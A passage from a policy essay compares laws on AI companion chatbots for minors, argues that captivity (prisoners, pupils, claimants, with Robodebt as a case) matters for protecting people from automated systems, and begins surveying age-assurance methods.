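Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested a feature that several of the new laws restrict. They showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot used the language of friendship and commitment, while in the other it made clear that it was not human and kept to information. More of the children preferred the friendly version, although they rated the two as similarly helpful. The children who preferred it tended to have weaker relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety.

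This is some of the best evidence for redesign, since the plainer chatbot was apparently almost as useful. It also suggests that the children most drawn to a friendly chatbot are the most likely to come to depend on it. But the children only read transcripts, and they may react differently after confiding in a chatbot for six months.

Longer experiments have mostly used adults. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to talk, so the loneliness may have come first. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with another person did. A chatbot could relieve someone's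 loneliness for an evening and still leave them with fewer friends after a year.

Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots by posing as teenagers with urgent health problems. Companion chatbots responded appropriately much less often than general assistants. Both kinds of product rely on similar language models, so the difference suggests that design matters a great deal.

None of these studies followed minors through months of using a companion or compared them with minors who had none. When it considered new restrictions, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) acknowledged that the full effects on children of turning to AI in place of human connection are unknown. The legislature acted anyway, which is defensible when children may be dying, but it means the choice between exclusion and redesign has so far rested on judgement.

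### The state laws compared

All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to refer suicidal users to help. Ten also add protections for minors. New York passed a second, stricter law in October. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* lists it as S9051-B in the state senate and A10379-C in the assembly.

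| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common core of the 12 laws | Any user; in most states, extra duties if the company knows or should know that the user is a minor | Disclose that it is AI; refer suicidal users to help; for minors, take reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulation and dependence | Already in force in New York, California and Hawaii; 2027 elsewhere |
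| California SB 243 | Any user; extra duties if the company knows that the user is a minor | The common disclosures and referrals; for minors, a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexual content | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | User under 18, or every user if the company doesn't establish ages | Risk assessments, protective defaults, parental controls, limits on what the chatbot may say, audits | 1 January 2027 for age checks; 1 July 2027 for most duties |
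| New York S9051-B | User under 18, or of unknown age | Remove 12 "unsafe" features | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | User under 18, and a chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Do not offer it to minors | 1 January 2027 |

The disclosures and reminders in the common core are easy to provide but probably weak, because a teenager can know that a chatbot is software and still not want to stop talking to it. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every hour for minors, while other states require one every three hours. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, but Sewell still became attached to one of them.

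### A 13-year-old under Adam's Law

Suppose the 13-year-old who confides in a companion chatbot every night lives in California. From July 2027, the chatbot will not, by default, carry anything personal from one conversation to the next. It can't send notifications to her phone. Each session ends after an hour, and she gets two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Her parents can also block the chatbot until she turns 16.

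The time limits also have a technical justification. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. An hour may still be long enough for that to happen, and the legislature did not explain in the statute why it chose that limit.

The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in her, claiming to have emotions, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, or praising her out of proportion to what she did. It may not tell her she needs to spend money to keep the relationship going. If the company decides she is in imminent danger of suicide, it must alert a linked parent or connect her directly to a crisis line. It can choose the crisis line when telling the parent would endanger her.

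Adam's Law resembles medical device regulation more than the other state laws do. A company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must document what it did about them. The duty depends on who could be harmed and applies again after each substantial change. The law also requires independent audits by 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption is odd because a small companion app may well be more dangerous to a child than a large company's assistant.

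On a plain reading, SB 1119 also seems to leave California with weaker chatbot rules for children in the first half of 2027 than it has now. The bill deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, and nothing in its text delays the deletion beyond 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July.

### Access that depends on the product

Connecticut's law instead bars companies from providing a minor with a companion that could foreseeably encourage harmful behaviour, offer unauthorised mental health services, engage in romantic or sexual interactions, or use manipulative tactics to keep the user talking, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. The law was enacted on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026), and its companion duties start on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's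 *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models*.

California's legislature had passed a similar bill, AB 1064, in September 2025. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of several harms, including encouraging self-harm or violence, engaging in sexual interactions, and putting validation of the user above accuracy or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He wrote that restrictions this broad might amount to a total ban for minors, who need to learn to use AI safely.

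Both measures apply only when the user is a child and the chatbot can do certain things, so adults may still use a flawed chatbot and children may use one without those flaws.

In principle, this resolves much of the dispute over whether to set limits by person or by capability. The limit protects the group at greater risk, but it lifts once a company builds something good enough, much as the age limits on insulin pumps fell when manufacturers produced evidence. It also covers old models that fall below ordinary capability thresholds.

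The word "capable" is a problem because a language model can produce almost any text, and nobody can guarantee that it will never produce something harmful. Suppose a company's safeguards let through only one harmful reply per ten million messages, and minors send its chatbot 50 million messages a day. Five harmful replies would get through daily. Because this is foreseeable, a strict reading would keep minors off the chatbot however good the safeguards became. Under Adam's Law, the same company could argue that it had taken reasonable measures.

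DLA Piper (2026) concludes that Connecticut's law may function as a ban on chatbots for under-18s. The law's definition of a companion is much broader than the one in AB 1064 and appears to include every general-purpose chatbot that consumers can use.

Opponents of AB 1064, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, added that some harms depend on facts the company doesn't have. Their example of weight-loss tips shows a real problem, because the same tips may help one teenager and encourage an eating disorder that another has never mentioned. They also made a debating point by asking what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old about Santa if the bill bars it from putting a child's beliefs above factual accuracy.

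A legislature could keep the two triggers but replace the capability standard with a measured failure rate. For example, it might let minors use a chatbot that fails in fewer than one in a million test conversations in which an auditor poses as a distressed teenager. Writing an acceptable failure rate into a law about children would make people uncomfortable. Without one, though, the law must either set a standard that no product can meet or require a "reasonable" effort that a court will define years later.

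### Shutting children out

Character.AI announced in October 2025, without waiting for legislation, that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chat from 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Minors could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with the characters. Character.AI's head of safety engineering told ABA Journal that the company was extending the ban to other countries.

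The gradual reduction was sensible, because some users have become distressed after sudden changes to companion chatbots. Where the teenagers went next matters more. The removal helped them if they returned to their friends, but it may have made things worse if they moved to a less careful app or to a general chatbot that will play a character on request. In a July 2026 letter opposing New York's bill, CCIA (2026) warned that strict rules would push minors towards foreign or underground companions. CCIA has an interest in that argument and offered no figures, but the warning is plausible because a free app is easy to replace.

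The law gives other companies a reason to follow Character.AI. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company that identifies minors and keeps them out only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. A company that lets them in takes on the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. A statute meant to make chatbots safer for children might therefore lead some of the companies best able to build such chatbots to exclude children instead.

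The case for excluding children is stronger with toys. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists SB 867, a California bill that would ban companion chatbots in toys. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that a talking teddy bear had told testers where to find knives and had discussed sexual topics. A four-year-old can't understand a notice that the bear is software, and she loses little by going without it because she has plenty of other toys.

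A ban on chatbot toys still needs a way to end, like the one that age limits on medical devices have. In a few years a manufacturer might have trials showing that its toy helps children's speech. A legislature could allow such a toy once the evidence was good enough, and pay for some of the research.

### Would New York's law stop a maths tutor?

New York chose redesign, with a law that bans twelve chatbot features when the user is a minor. The law covers any generative AI with a conversational interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to apps marketed as virtual girlfriends.

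Common Sense Media, which helped develop the bill with the state's attorney general, argues that it needs to be this broad. According to its fact sheet, children who start with homework and drift into personal subjects are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. When the bill passed, Common Sense Media (2026) said that a chatbot can quickly go from "being a homework helper to a sexualized relationship or even a suicide coach". The wording is lurid, but Adam Raine did begin with schoolwork, and a law limited to products sold as companions might not have covered the one he used.

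Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology sector, objected that the law could restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* made much the same objection to an earlier version, saying it would deprive minors of essential educational access.

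The New York State Senate text doesn't forbid any of these uses. It exempts chatbots that only provide research or technical assistance, if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A coding tool that responds only to questions about code probably qualifies, but a general chatbot that helps with code doesn't, though it may still help once the twelve features are removed.

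Removing these features from a tutor is hard. Suppose the 13-year-old asks for help with fractions. The chatbot may not say or imply that it has a professional relationship with her or is an authority figure, so it should avoid calling itself her teacher. It can't present a comment on her essay as its own opinion. Flattery is forbidden, and someone will have to decide whether that includes saying "great work" when the work was only fair. The chatbot also may not use "matters personal to the user" from an earlier session. If her trouble with denominators counts as a personal matter, the tutor will have to identify it again in each session.

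Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Tech:NYC's objection is therefore exaggerated but not baseless. A cautious company might shut minors out rather than argue about "great work" in court, and a redesign law would then have the same result as a ban. The attorney general can write rules that settle some of this, and a sentence exempting a pupil's record of schoolwork would remove much of the problem. California's definition of memory already does roughly this by leaving out educational settings.

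The rule on memory has a more serious flaw, because it covers information about the user's mental health from any previous session and has no exception for safety. Suppose a girl writes on Monday that she has been hurting herself, and on Wednesday asks the same chatbot how to hide marks on her arms. A chatbot that could use Monday's conversation would recognise the danger, but on a literal reading, New York's law forbids it from doing so. Adam's Law avoids this by exempting information necessary for the child's safety, and Oregon's law requires extra intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. New York's attorney general should clarify this before anything else.

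### Congress, Australia and China

Bills in Congress take both approaches. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. The *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0*, a bipartisan bill from Senators Husted and Kim, would instead sort chatbots into three tiers by purpose. An educational chatbot would have to remind minors every three hours that it isn't human. A companionship chatbot could not retain memory of earlier conversations with a minor and would have to suggest a break every 90 minutes. Minors could use a therapy chatbot only under a licensed professional's supervision.

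The tiers neatly combine person and task triggers, but they depend on each chatbot having a main purpose. A general chatbot exists for neither education nor companionship, so a company could argue that it belongs in no tier. The bill also requires companies to tell a parent whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts to a companionship chatbot. Unlike Adam's Law, it makes no exception for parents who are themselves dangerous. Teenagers who know that a parent will be told may keep their suicidal thoughts to themselves.

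Australia regulates what AI companions say to children. Industry codes that its online safety regulator registered in September 2025 took effect in March 2026. They require companies to prevent AI companions from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and to check users' ages where a chatbot could produce such material. A companion that avoids these subjects may still be as affectionate towards a lonely 13-year-old as its maker chooses. New York's law and the EU's proposed KIDS Act, which targets simulated relationships, go further on this point.

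In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China went further still, publishing draft rules on AI that imitates human personality and emotional interaction. The draft would require a guardian's explicit consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, and the guardian could see summaries of the minor's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Companies would have to watch all users for signs of dependence and prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user said they intended to kill themselves, a human employee would have to take over the conversation.

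The draft also singled out older people, whom the American state laws don't mention. Companies would have to encourage elderly users to name an emergency contact, and alert that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. They also could not offer elderly users a chatbot that simulates a relative. This ban might well protect the man with early dementia, since a chatbot that speaks as his daughter could persuade him to hand over money. But it would also stop a clear-headed elderly widower from hearing an imitation of his wife's voice, while allowing it for a 40-year-old widower whose grief may be just as dangerous to him. And to detect dependence in everyone, a company has to monitor everyone's feelings, which is a serious loss of privacy in any country and a worrying one where the state can demand the data.

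### Agents that send email and spend money

These rules mainly cover conversation. A personal agent such as OpenAI's Dots can also browse, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. Suppose a company offers an agent like this to a 15-year-old.

New York's definition is broad enough to include the agent, but the twelve features are the wrong ones for limiting its autonomy. The agent may not ask the child, unprompted, whether she is sad, but it may notice that she has worked through dinner and offer to order a pizza, because that isn't a question about her emotions. The law doesn't require anyone else to approve the order, or to approve an email the agent sends to her teacher. The limit on memory might restrict the agent more, although it is unclear whether an entry in a connected calendar counts as information acquired from the user.

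Adam's Law would apply to the agent only if it counts as a companion, meaning it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over time. A chatty agent with a long memory may well qualify. The company would then have to consider financial harm in its risk assessment, and a family could sue over losses of more than $1,000. But the daily limit applies to time spent chatting, so an agent that works alone for nine hours after a two-minute conversation would use only two minutes of it. Turning off notifications would stop the agent from interrupting her, but it could still act.

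The federal tier system probably wouldn't cover the agent, since the agent's purpose is neither education nor companionship. The Chinese draft's spending control targeted what children pay inside a companion app, so it would do little to limit a pizza order.

Older law fills part of the gap. American minors can generally cancel their contracts, and in 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a federal complaint that it had charged parents for purchases their children made without permission. A refund can correct a payment months later, but it can't undo an angry email that the agent sent to the whole class.

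Asking the user first is also a weaker safeguard when the user is a child. Dots ask for consent before they buy something, but the law elsewhere treats a 15-year-old's consent as unreliable. A sensible limit would let the agent search and draft freely but require a parent to approve purchases above a set amount. Email is more difficult because few 15-year-olds would accept a parent reading every message. A delay of a few minutes before sending might protect them better than supervision they would get around. None of the laws described here requires parental approval for purchases or a delay before sending email.

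### Telling the two apart

A trial could compare exclusion with redesign. With parents' permission, researchers would randomly assign teenagers who already use companions to keep the ordinary chatbot, switch to a version without memory, unprompted messages or talk of friendship, or stop using companions for six months. If those with the redesigned version did as well as those who stopped, and better than those who kept the ordinary one, redesign would be enough. If they did worse than those who stopped, the case for exclusion would be much stronger. If those who stopped did worst, supporters of both exclusion and redesign would have to reconsider their positions.

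The trial would need about 390 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference in loneliness (a fifth of a standard deviation). Detecting a difference of the same size between the effects on teenagers and adults would take roughly twice as many people in every group, including the adult groups. That comparison matters because if the features harm adults as much, an age limit protects too few people. Suicides are far too rare for a trial of this size to measure. Researchers would have to watch participants closely and withdraw anyone in danger.

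New York and Connecticut are about to run a rougher version of this experiment. From 1 January 2027, New York will require companies to redesign their companions, while Connecticut's law may lead them to shut minors out. There are many similar towns on either side of the states' shared border, so if companies do respond differently, researchers could compare teenagers' sleep, friendships and emergency department visits before and after that date. Some Connecticut teenagers will lie about their age or find another app, but this would happen under any ban, so a study should count it. Hospitals already keep records of emergency visits, but nobody routinely records how lonely teenagers are or how many friends they see in a week, so researchers would have to start asking them before January.

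## Does having no way out count more than age or illness?

A 13-year-old can stop using a companion chatbot, even if she finds that hard, but she can't opt out of the software her school uses to scan what she writes on its computers, because the school chose it and the law requires her to attend. A 17-year-old at the same school has the same problem, and so does a healthy adult whose employer or benefits office uses software she can't refuse.

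Captivity is a relation between a person and whoever controls the system. A fit 30-year-old prisoner may understand a risk-scoring program better than the guards do, but he can't opt out of it. A frail 85-year-old woman may get confused by an online shopping assistant, but she can delete it and phone the shop, so she is vulnerable without being captive. If her council then makes the assistant the only way to order the meals she lives on, she becomes captive, although her health hasn't changed.

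Having no way out matters because a person can notice an error and still not get it corrected. Suppose a healthy benefit claimant notices 90% of the errors in her payments, but the agency fixes only 30% of those she reports, so 73% of the errors go uncorrected. The man with early dementia notices only 40% of his payment agent's errors, but his bank reverses every one he reports, so 60% go uncorrected. On these invented numbers, the healthy claimant is worse protected than he is. If he depended on the agency too, 88% of its errors would go uncorrected, which is worse than with either illness or captivity alone.

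### Who counts as captive

Hardly anyone is completely unable to leave, so the line depends on what leaving would cost.

| Person | What stops them leaving | How they could refuse the system and stay |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | The law requires schooling, and a parent chooses the school | A teacher marks the work or checks on the pupil |
| Care-home resident | She is often legally free to go, but would lose her home and daily care | Staff look in on her and the home removes the sensor |
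| Detained psychiatric patient | The law holds him until a clinician or tribunal releases him | A nurse does the observation, if that is safe |
| Employee | She would lose her wages | A manager makes the assessment |
| Benefit claimant | He would lose the money for rent and food | An official makes the decision |

Employees are the hardest group to classify because some can leave much more easily than others. A programmer with three job offers can quit over a monitoring system, while a warehouse worker with two children and no savings probably can't. A law could base protection on each worker's finances, but this would bring back the intrusive sorting that a captivity test is supposed to avoid. It is simpler to treat all employees as captive and accept that this protects some people who could have left.

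Without some limit, the idea would apply to everyone who dislikes their bank's chatbot. One workable test is whether a person who refused the system would lose their liberty, home, income, care or schooling. The last column of the table matters as much as the test, because an institution can end someone's captivity to a system without releasing them, for example by letting a prisoner choose a human assessor without losing anything by it.

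### Dependence and power in the AI Act

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, which guides the European Commission's additions to the high-risk list, comes close to this test. One criterion is how far people depend on the system's result, particularly where "for practical or legal reasons it is not reasonably possible to opt-out". Another is an imbalance of power between the people affected and the deployer, the organisation using the system. The article lists age only as one possible source of that imbalance, alongside status, authority, knowledge, and economic or social circumstances.

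The Commission must also consider how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily someone can reverse the result. Article 7 therefore considers both whether people have a way out and how autonomous the system is, which most of the Act treats separately. But a prisoner or claimant cannot rely on these criteria in court.

In *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act*, Cabral argues that amending a list in this way neither protects fundamental rights well nor gives businesses legal certainty. He would have preferred a test. One built on Article 7 would let a regulator ask whether the residents of a particular care home could refuse its monitoring system. But the home would find it harder to predict the answer, so certainty for businesses might not improve much.

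### Reading emotions at work and at school

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act forbids employers and educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies regardless of a person's age or confidence. The European Commission justifies it on the grounds that the science behind emotion recognition is doubtful, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, and that workers and students are in a weak position in what it calls "asymmetric relationships".

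According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Commission reads "workplace" and "education" broadly enough to include recruitment and admissions, but reads the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses need a certified medical device, and an employer can't justify general monitoring for stress or burnout as medical. The safety exception protects life and health but not property. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so software that looks for despair in a pupil's essay falls outside it. A system that detects fatigue in a pilot also falls outside it.

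Hungary's data protection authority had used similar reasoning in 2022 against Budapest Bank, which analysed the emotions in recorded customer calls. The authority told the bank to stop, and said that employees' interests needed a separate assessment because of their subordinate status.

The emotion-recognition ban's largest gap concerns people who are less able to leave than employees are. A prison generally may not use cameras to read its guards' emotions, because the prison is their workplace, even though they can resign. The ban doesn't normally stop it from using the cameras to read prisoners' emotions. Care homes and benefits offices can also use the technology on residents and claimants. These uses count as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk uses don't start until December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI systems that make sexual images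 of people without their consent, but left the emotion-recognition ban unchanged.

### What researchers may ask of a prisoner

The United States has restricted research on prisoners since 1978. Drug companies had tested their products in American prisons for decades, and many prisoners took part because the studies paid far more than prison jobs. The rules, Subpart C of 45 CFR 46, are based on the concern that prison may affect a person's ability to make "a truly voluntary and uncoerced decision" (as reproduced in Saint Louis University's *Subpart C*), not on an assumption that prisoners understand less than other people.

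Before a study of prisoners starts, a review board must find that the rewards for taking part are not so attractive, compared with ordinary prison life, that they would distort a prisoner's view of the risks. The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept. Prison staff may not pick participants arbitrarily, and parole boards may not take participation into account. Most of the review board's members must have no connection with the prison, and at least one must be a prisoner or someone qualified to represent prisoners.

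The research must also fit a permitted category, such as the study of imprisonment itself or of conditions that particularly affect prisoners. *Subpart C*, the US Department of Health and Human Services page on these rules, treats a 2003 waiver for epidemiology as a narrow fifth category.

NIH's *Research Involving Vulnerable Populations* explains that the protection also covers anyone who becomes a prisoner during a study. If a woman enrolls in March and goes to jail in June, her age and diagnosis haven't changed, but the researchers must now give her this added protection.

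The rules apply to research that the health department conducts or supports, according to eCFR's *Title 45*. The National Academies' *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) found that only two agencies outside the department, the CIA and the Social Security Administration, had adopted them. A private AI project can therefore fall outside the rules. Securus, which provides phone service to US prisons, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that it had trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. The prisoners knew the company recorded their calls, but many had no other practical way to talk to their families.

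Some prisoners also objected to the protection. When the FDA tried to adopt nearly the same rules, prisoners who wanted to join its studies sued, and the FDA still has no equivalent rules.

### How Robodebt made a debt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It is probably the best-documented case of how an automated system can harm people who can't get away from it. Sums below are in Australian dollars.

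Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only a total from each employer, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared that total with what the recipient had declared. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the recipient's earnings for each one.

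Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming anything, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The system averages her $13,000 income over all 26 fortnights, which gives $500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (an invented rule), the system calculates that the agency overpaid her by $200 in each fortnight she was out of work, or $2,600 in total. A 10% penalty brings this to $2,860, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

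For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but officials treated a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and contacted the recipient or her employer before raising a debt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the official inquiry, says that from September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 notices a week.

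The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so officials had reason to expect the system would average most people's income by default. By late January 2017, it had done so for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

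People could not escape repayment by giving up the benefit. The department deducted repayments from current recipients' benefits. For former recipients, it used debt collectors and could seize their tax refunds.

### Who could contest it

A recipient could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to cancel a debt, but she first had to work out how the department had calculated it, which the notices didn't explain. Several tribunal members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department then corrected the debts of the recipients in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level, so later claimants were unlikely to hear about them.

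The department tried something similar when a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019. It recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In a second case, Amato, the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt, and in November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful.

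The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, did no better. He reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the legislation, and ministers then cited his report against their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The Commission called both cases serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

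### What it cost

The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay a further $112 million.

In June 2026 another judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, while the budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that claimants should receive their money before the end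 of 2026, seven years after the averaging stopped.

Refunds couldn't repair all the harm. People had gone without food to pay debts they didn't owe, and bereaved relatives told the court about suicides. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner's dismay that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other watchdogs had not hindered the scheme.

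Robodebt was one of at least two unlawful methods the agency used to calculate debts. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes a separate set of debts worth $4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people, who had already repaid 91% of the money. The department started collecting again after a court largely accepted its method for recalculating these debts.

### A capability trigger would have missed it

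Robodebt's central step was simple division, and it used no trained model, so no capability threshold would have applied. Yet it had a great deal of autonomy, because the government had removed the official who used to look at the file before raising a debt.

Even the EU's task-based list, which includes decisions about benefits, would probably not have covered Robodebt. The AI Act applies only to systems that infer how to generate their outputs, and Robodebt used a fixed formula written by officials. A limit based on whether people have a way out would have to cover automated decisions of every kind. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) took this approach when it recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.

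The scheme is weaker evidence on whether having no way out predicts harm better than age or illness does. Having no way out explains how one bad formula reached 433,000 people, many of them healthy and of working age. But almost everyone in the scheme was in that position, so it can't show how people who were free to leave would have fared under the same formula. Personal vulnerability clearly mattered within the group. Some recipients had no means of using an online system, and people already short of money or in distress were least able to cope with a demand for thousands of dollars.

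The commission's recommendations reflect both. It wanted staff to record anything that limited a recipient's ability to deal with a debt notice, and to speak to the recipient before deleting that record. It also wanted the agency to remove any feature that let such records expire automatically.

### Scanning pupils' schoolwork

Schools in the United States use AI every day on pupils, who are a captive group. Many school districts pay a company called Gaggle to monitor pupils' accounts, using AI to look for signs of self-harm, violence or nudity in documents, messages and pictures. In August 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the software had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 alerts about homework.

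Some mistakes had consequences before anyone could correct them. The software flagged pictures by pupils in a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the pupils' accounts, and the school called the pupils in. They could show the pictures were innocent only because some had kept copies elsewhere. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations. Some of these may have saved a child's life, but it would be frightening for a teenager to be hospitalised by mistake because of something she wrote.

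Lawrence officials said that the software had also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those children would otherwise have died, many people would accept 800 false alarms. But nobody knows how many of those children a teacher or friend would have noticed anyway. RAND researchers who reviewed this kind of monitoring in 2023 found little evidence about its benefits or harms.

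Age matters less here than access to another computer. A 13-year-old with her own laptop can keep a private diary on it, while a 17-year-old who has only the school's machine can't. Districts could let families in some schools opt out of the software and compare how often each group gets help in a crisis, although the families who opt out may differ from the rest. They could also stop the software from deleting anything until a person has looked at it, which would protect pupils of every age without requiring them to prove anything.

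### Inspecting the institution

Captivity is easier to establish than most kinds of vulnerability. A prisoner doesn't have to show that he is ill or easily misled, and the prison can't deny knowing that he is there. Regulators also know where every prison and school is, whereas they would have to find lonely chatbot users before protecting them. At a prison or school, an inspector can ask for the contract, the error records and the name of the person who can overrule the software.

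However, an inspector would often be questioning the same institution that chose the system, perhaps because the system needed fewer staff. That institution also handles complaints, and a care-home resident may hesitate to criticise the people who wash her. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how serious this problem can be when the institution is the state. The department knew of doubts about the scheme's legality, controlled much of what the Ombudsman saw, and could settle awkward cases one at a time. Taxpayers paid the compensation rather than the officials responsible.

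So the institution's own assurances aren't enough. The Royal Commission recommended that departments publish the rules behind automated decisions for outside experts to examine, and that the government consider a body with the power to audit those decisions. It also recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. The prisoner research rules offer another model, requiring that most members of the review board have no connection with the prison. A similar board could decide whether a prison may use a risk-scoring program, though its members would need information about the program's errors as well as its promotional material.

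Some new laws are weaker where people have less choice. Adam's Law exempts some chatbots supplied by colleges and employers. One reason is that a college's enrolment assistant is unlikely to pose as a romantic partner. But a 17-year-old apprentice can more easily delete an app she chose than one her employer tells her to use.

Limits on AI autonomy can also harm captive people. A prison with too few teachers might offer an AI tutor that works without supervision, and a ban on autonomous systems in prisons would leave some prisoners with no lessons. The prisoners who sued over the FDA's rules would probably recognise this problem. Instead of banning the tutor, the prison could let prisoners decline it without losing privileges, and could withhold the transcripts from the parole board.

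## Can a rule find the people it protects?

A prison knows who its prisoners are, but a chatbot company may know only a user's email address and whatever date of birth the user typed in. It has to find out a user's age before it can treat a 13-year-old differently from an adult. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age band. Some methods rely on proof and others on estimates, and all of them let some children through and stop some adults.

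### Dates of birth and documents

The simplest method is to ask users their age, by having them tick a box or enter a date of birth. Only the company sees the answer, but a child can easily get past the check by lying. Since July 2025, British law has required services that allow pornography, or material promoting suicide or self-harm, to use "highly effective" checks to keep children away from it. Ofcom, the regulator, does not count self-declaration as highly effective, according to its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Asking is still worthwhile, because some children answer honestly and few adults claim to be children.

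Identity document checks are much harder to get around. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie so that software can compare the two faces. An outside firm often does the checking. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users send their selfie or document to Persona, which deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age.

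This arrangement keeps the document away from the company that holds the conversations, but it creates another place documents can leak from. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which an outside firm had used to handle age appeals. Document checks also don't work for people without documents, including many 16-year-olds.

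Some services accept a credit card or confirmation from a bank instead. In Ofcom's sample, 96% of people who used bank confirmation passed as adults, compared with 73% for photo documents and 40% for credit cards. These figures suggest that a company's choice of method affects how many adults get in, but they don't measure accuracy, because different people choose each method and some give up halfway.

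### Estimating age from a face

In a facial check, the user takes a selfie or a short video. Software trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age, and the company often receives only a yes or no. Some versions run entirely on the user's phone, so nobody else sees the picture. "Liveness" checks are designed to catch users who hold up a photograph of an adult. On the pornography sites that Ofcom analysed, facial estimation accounted for 68% of completed age checks.

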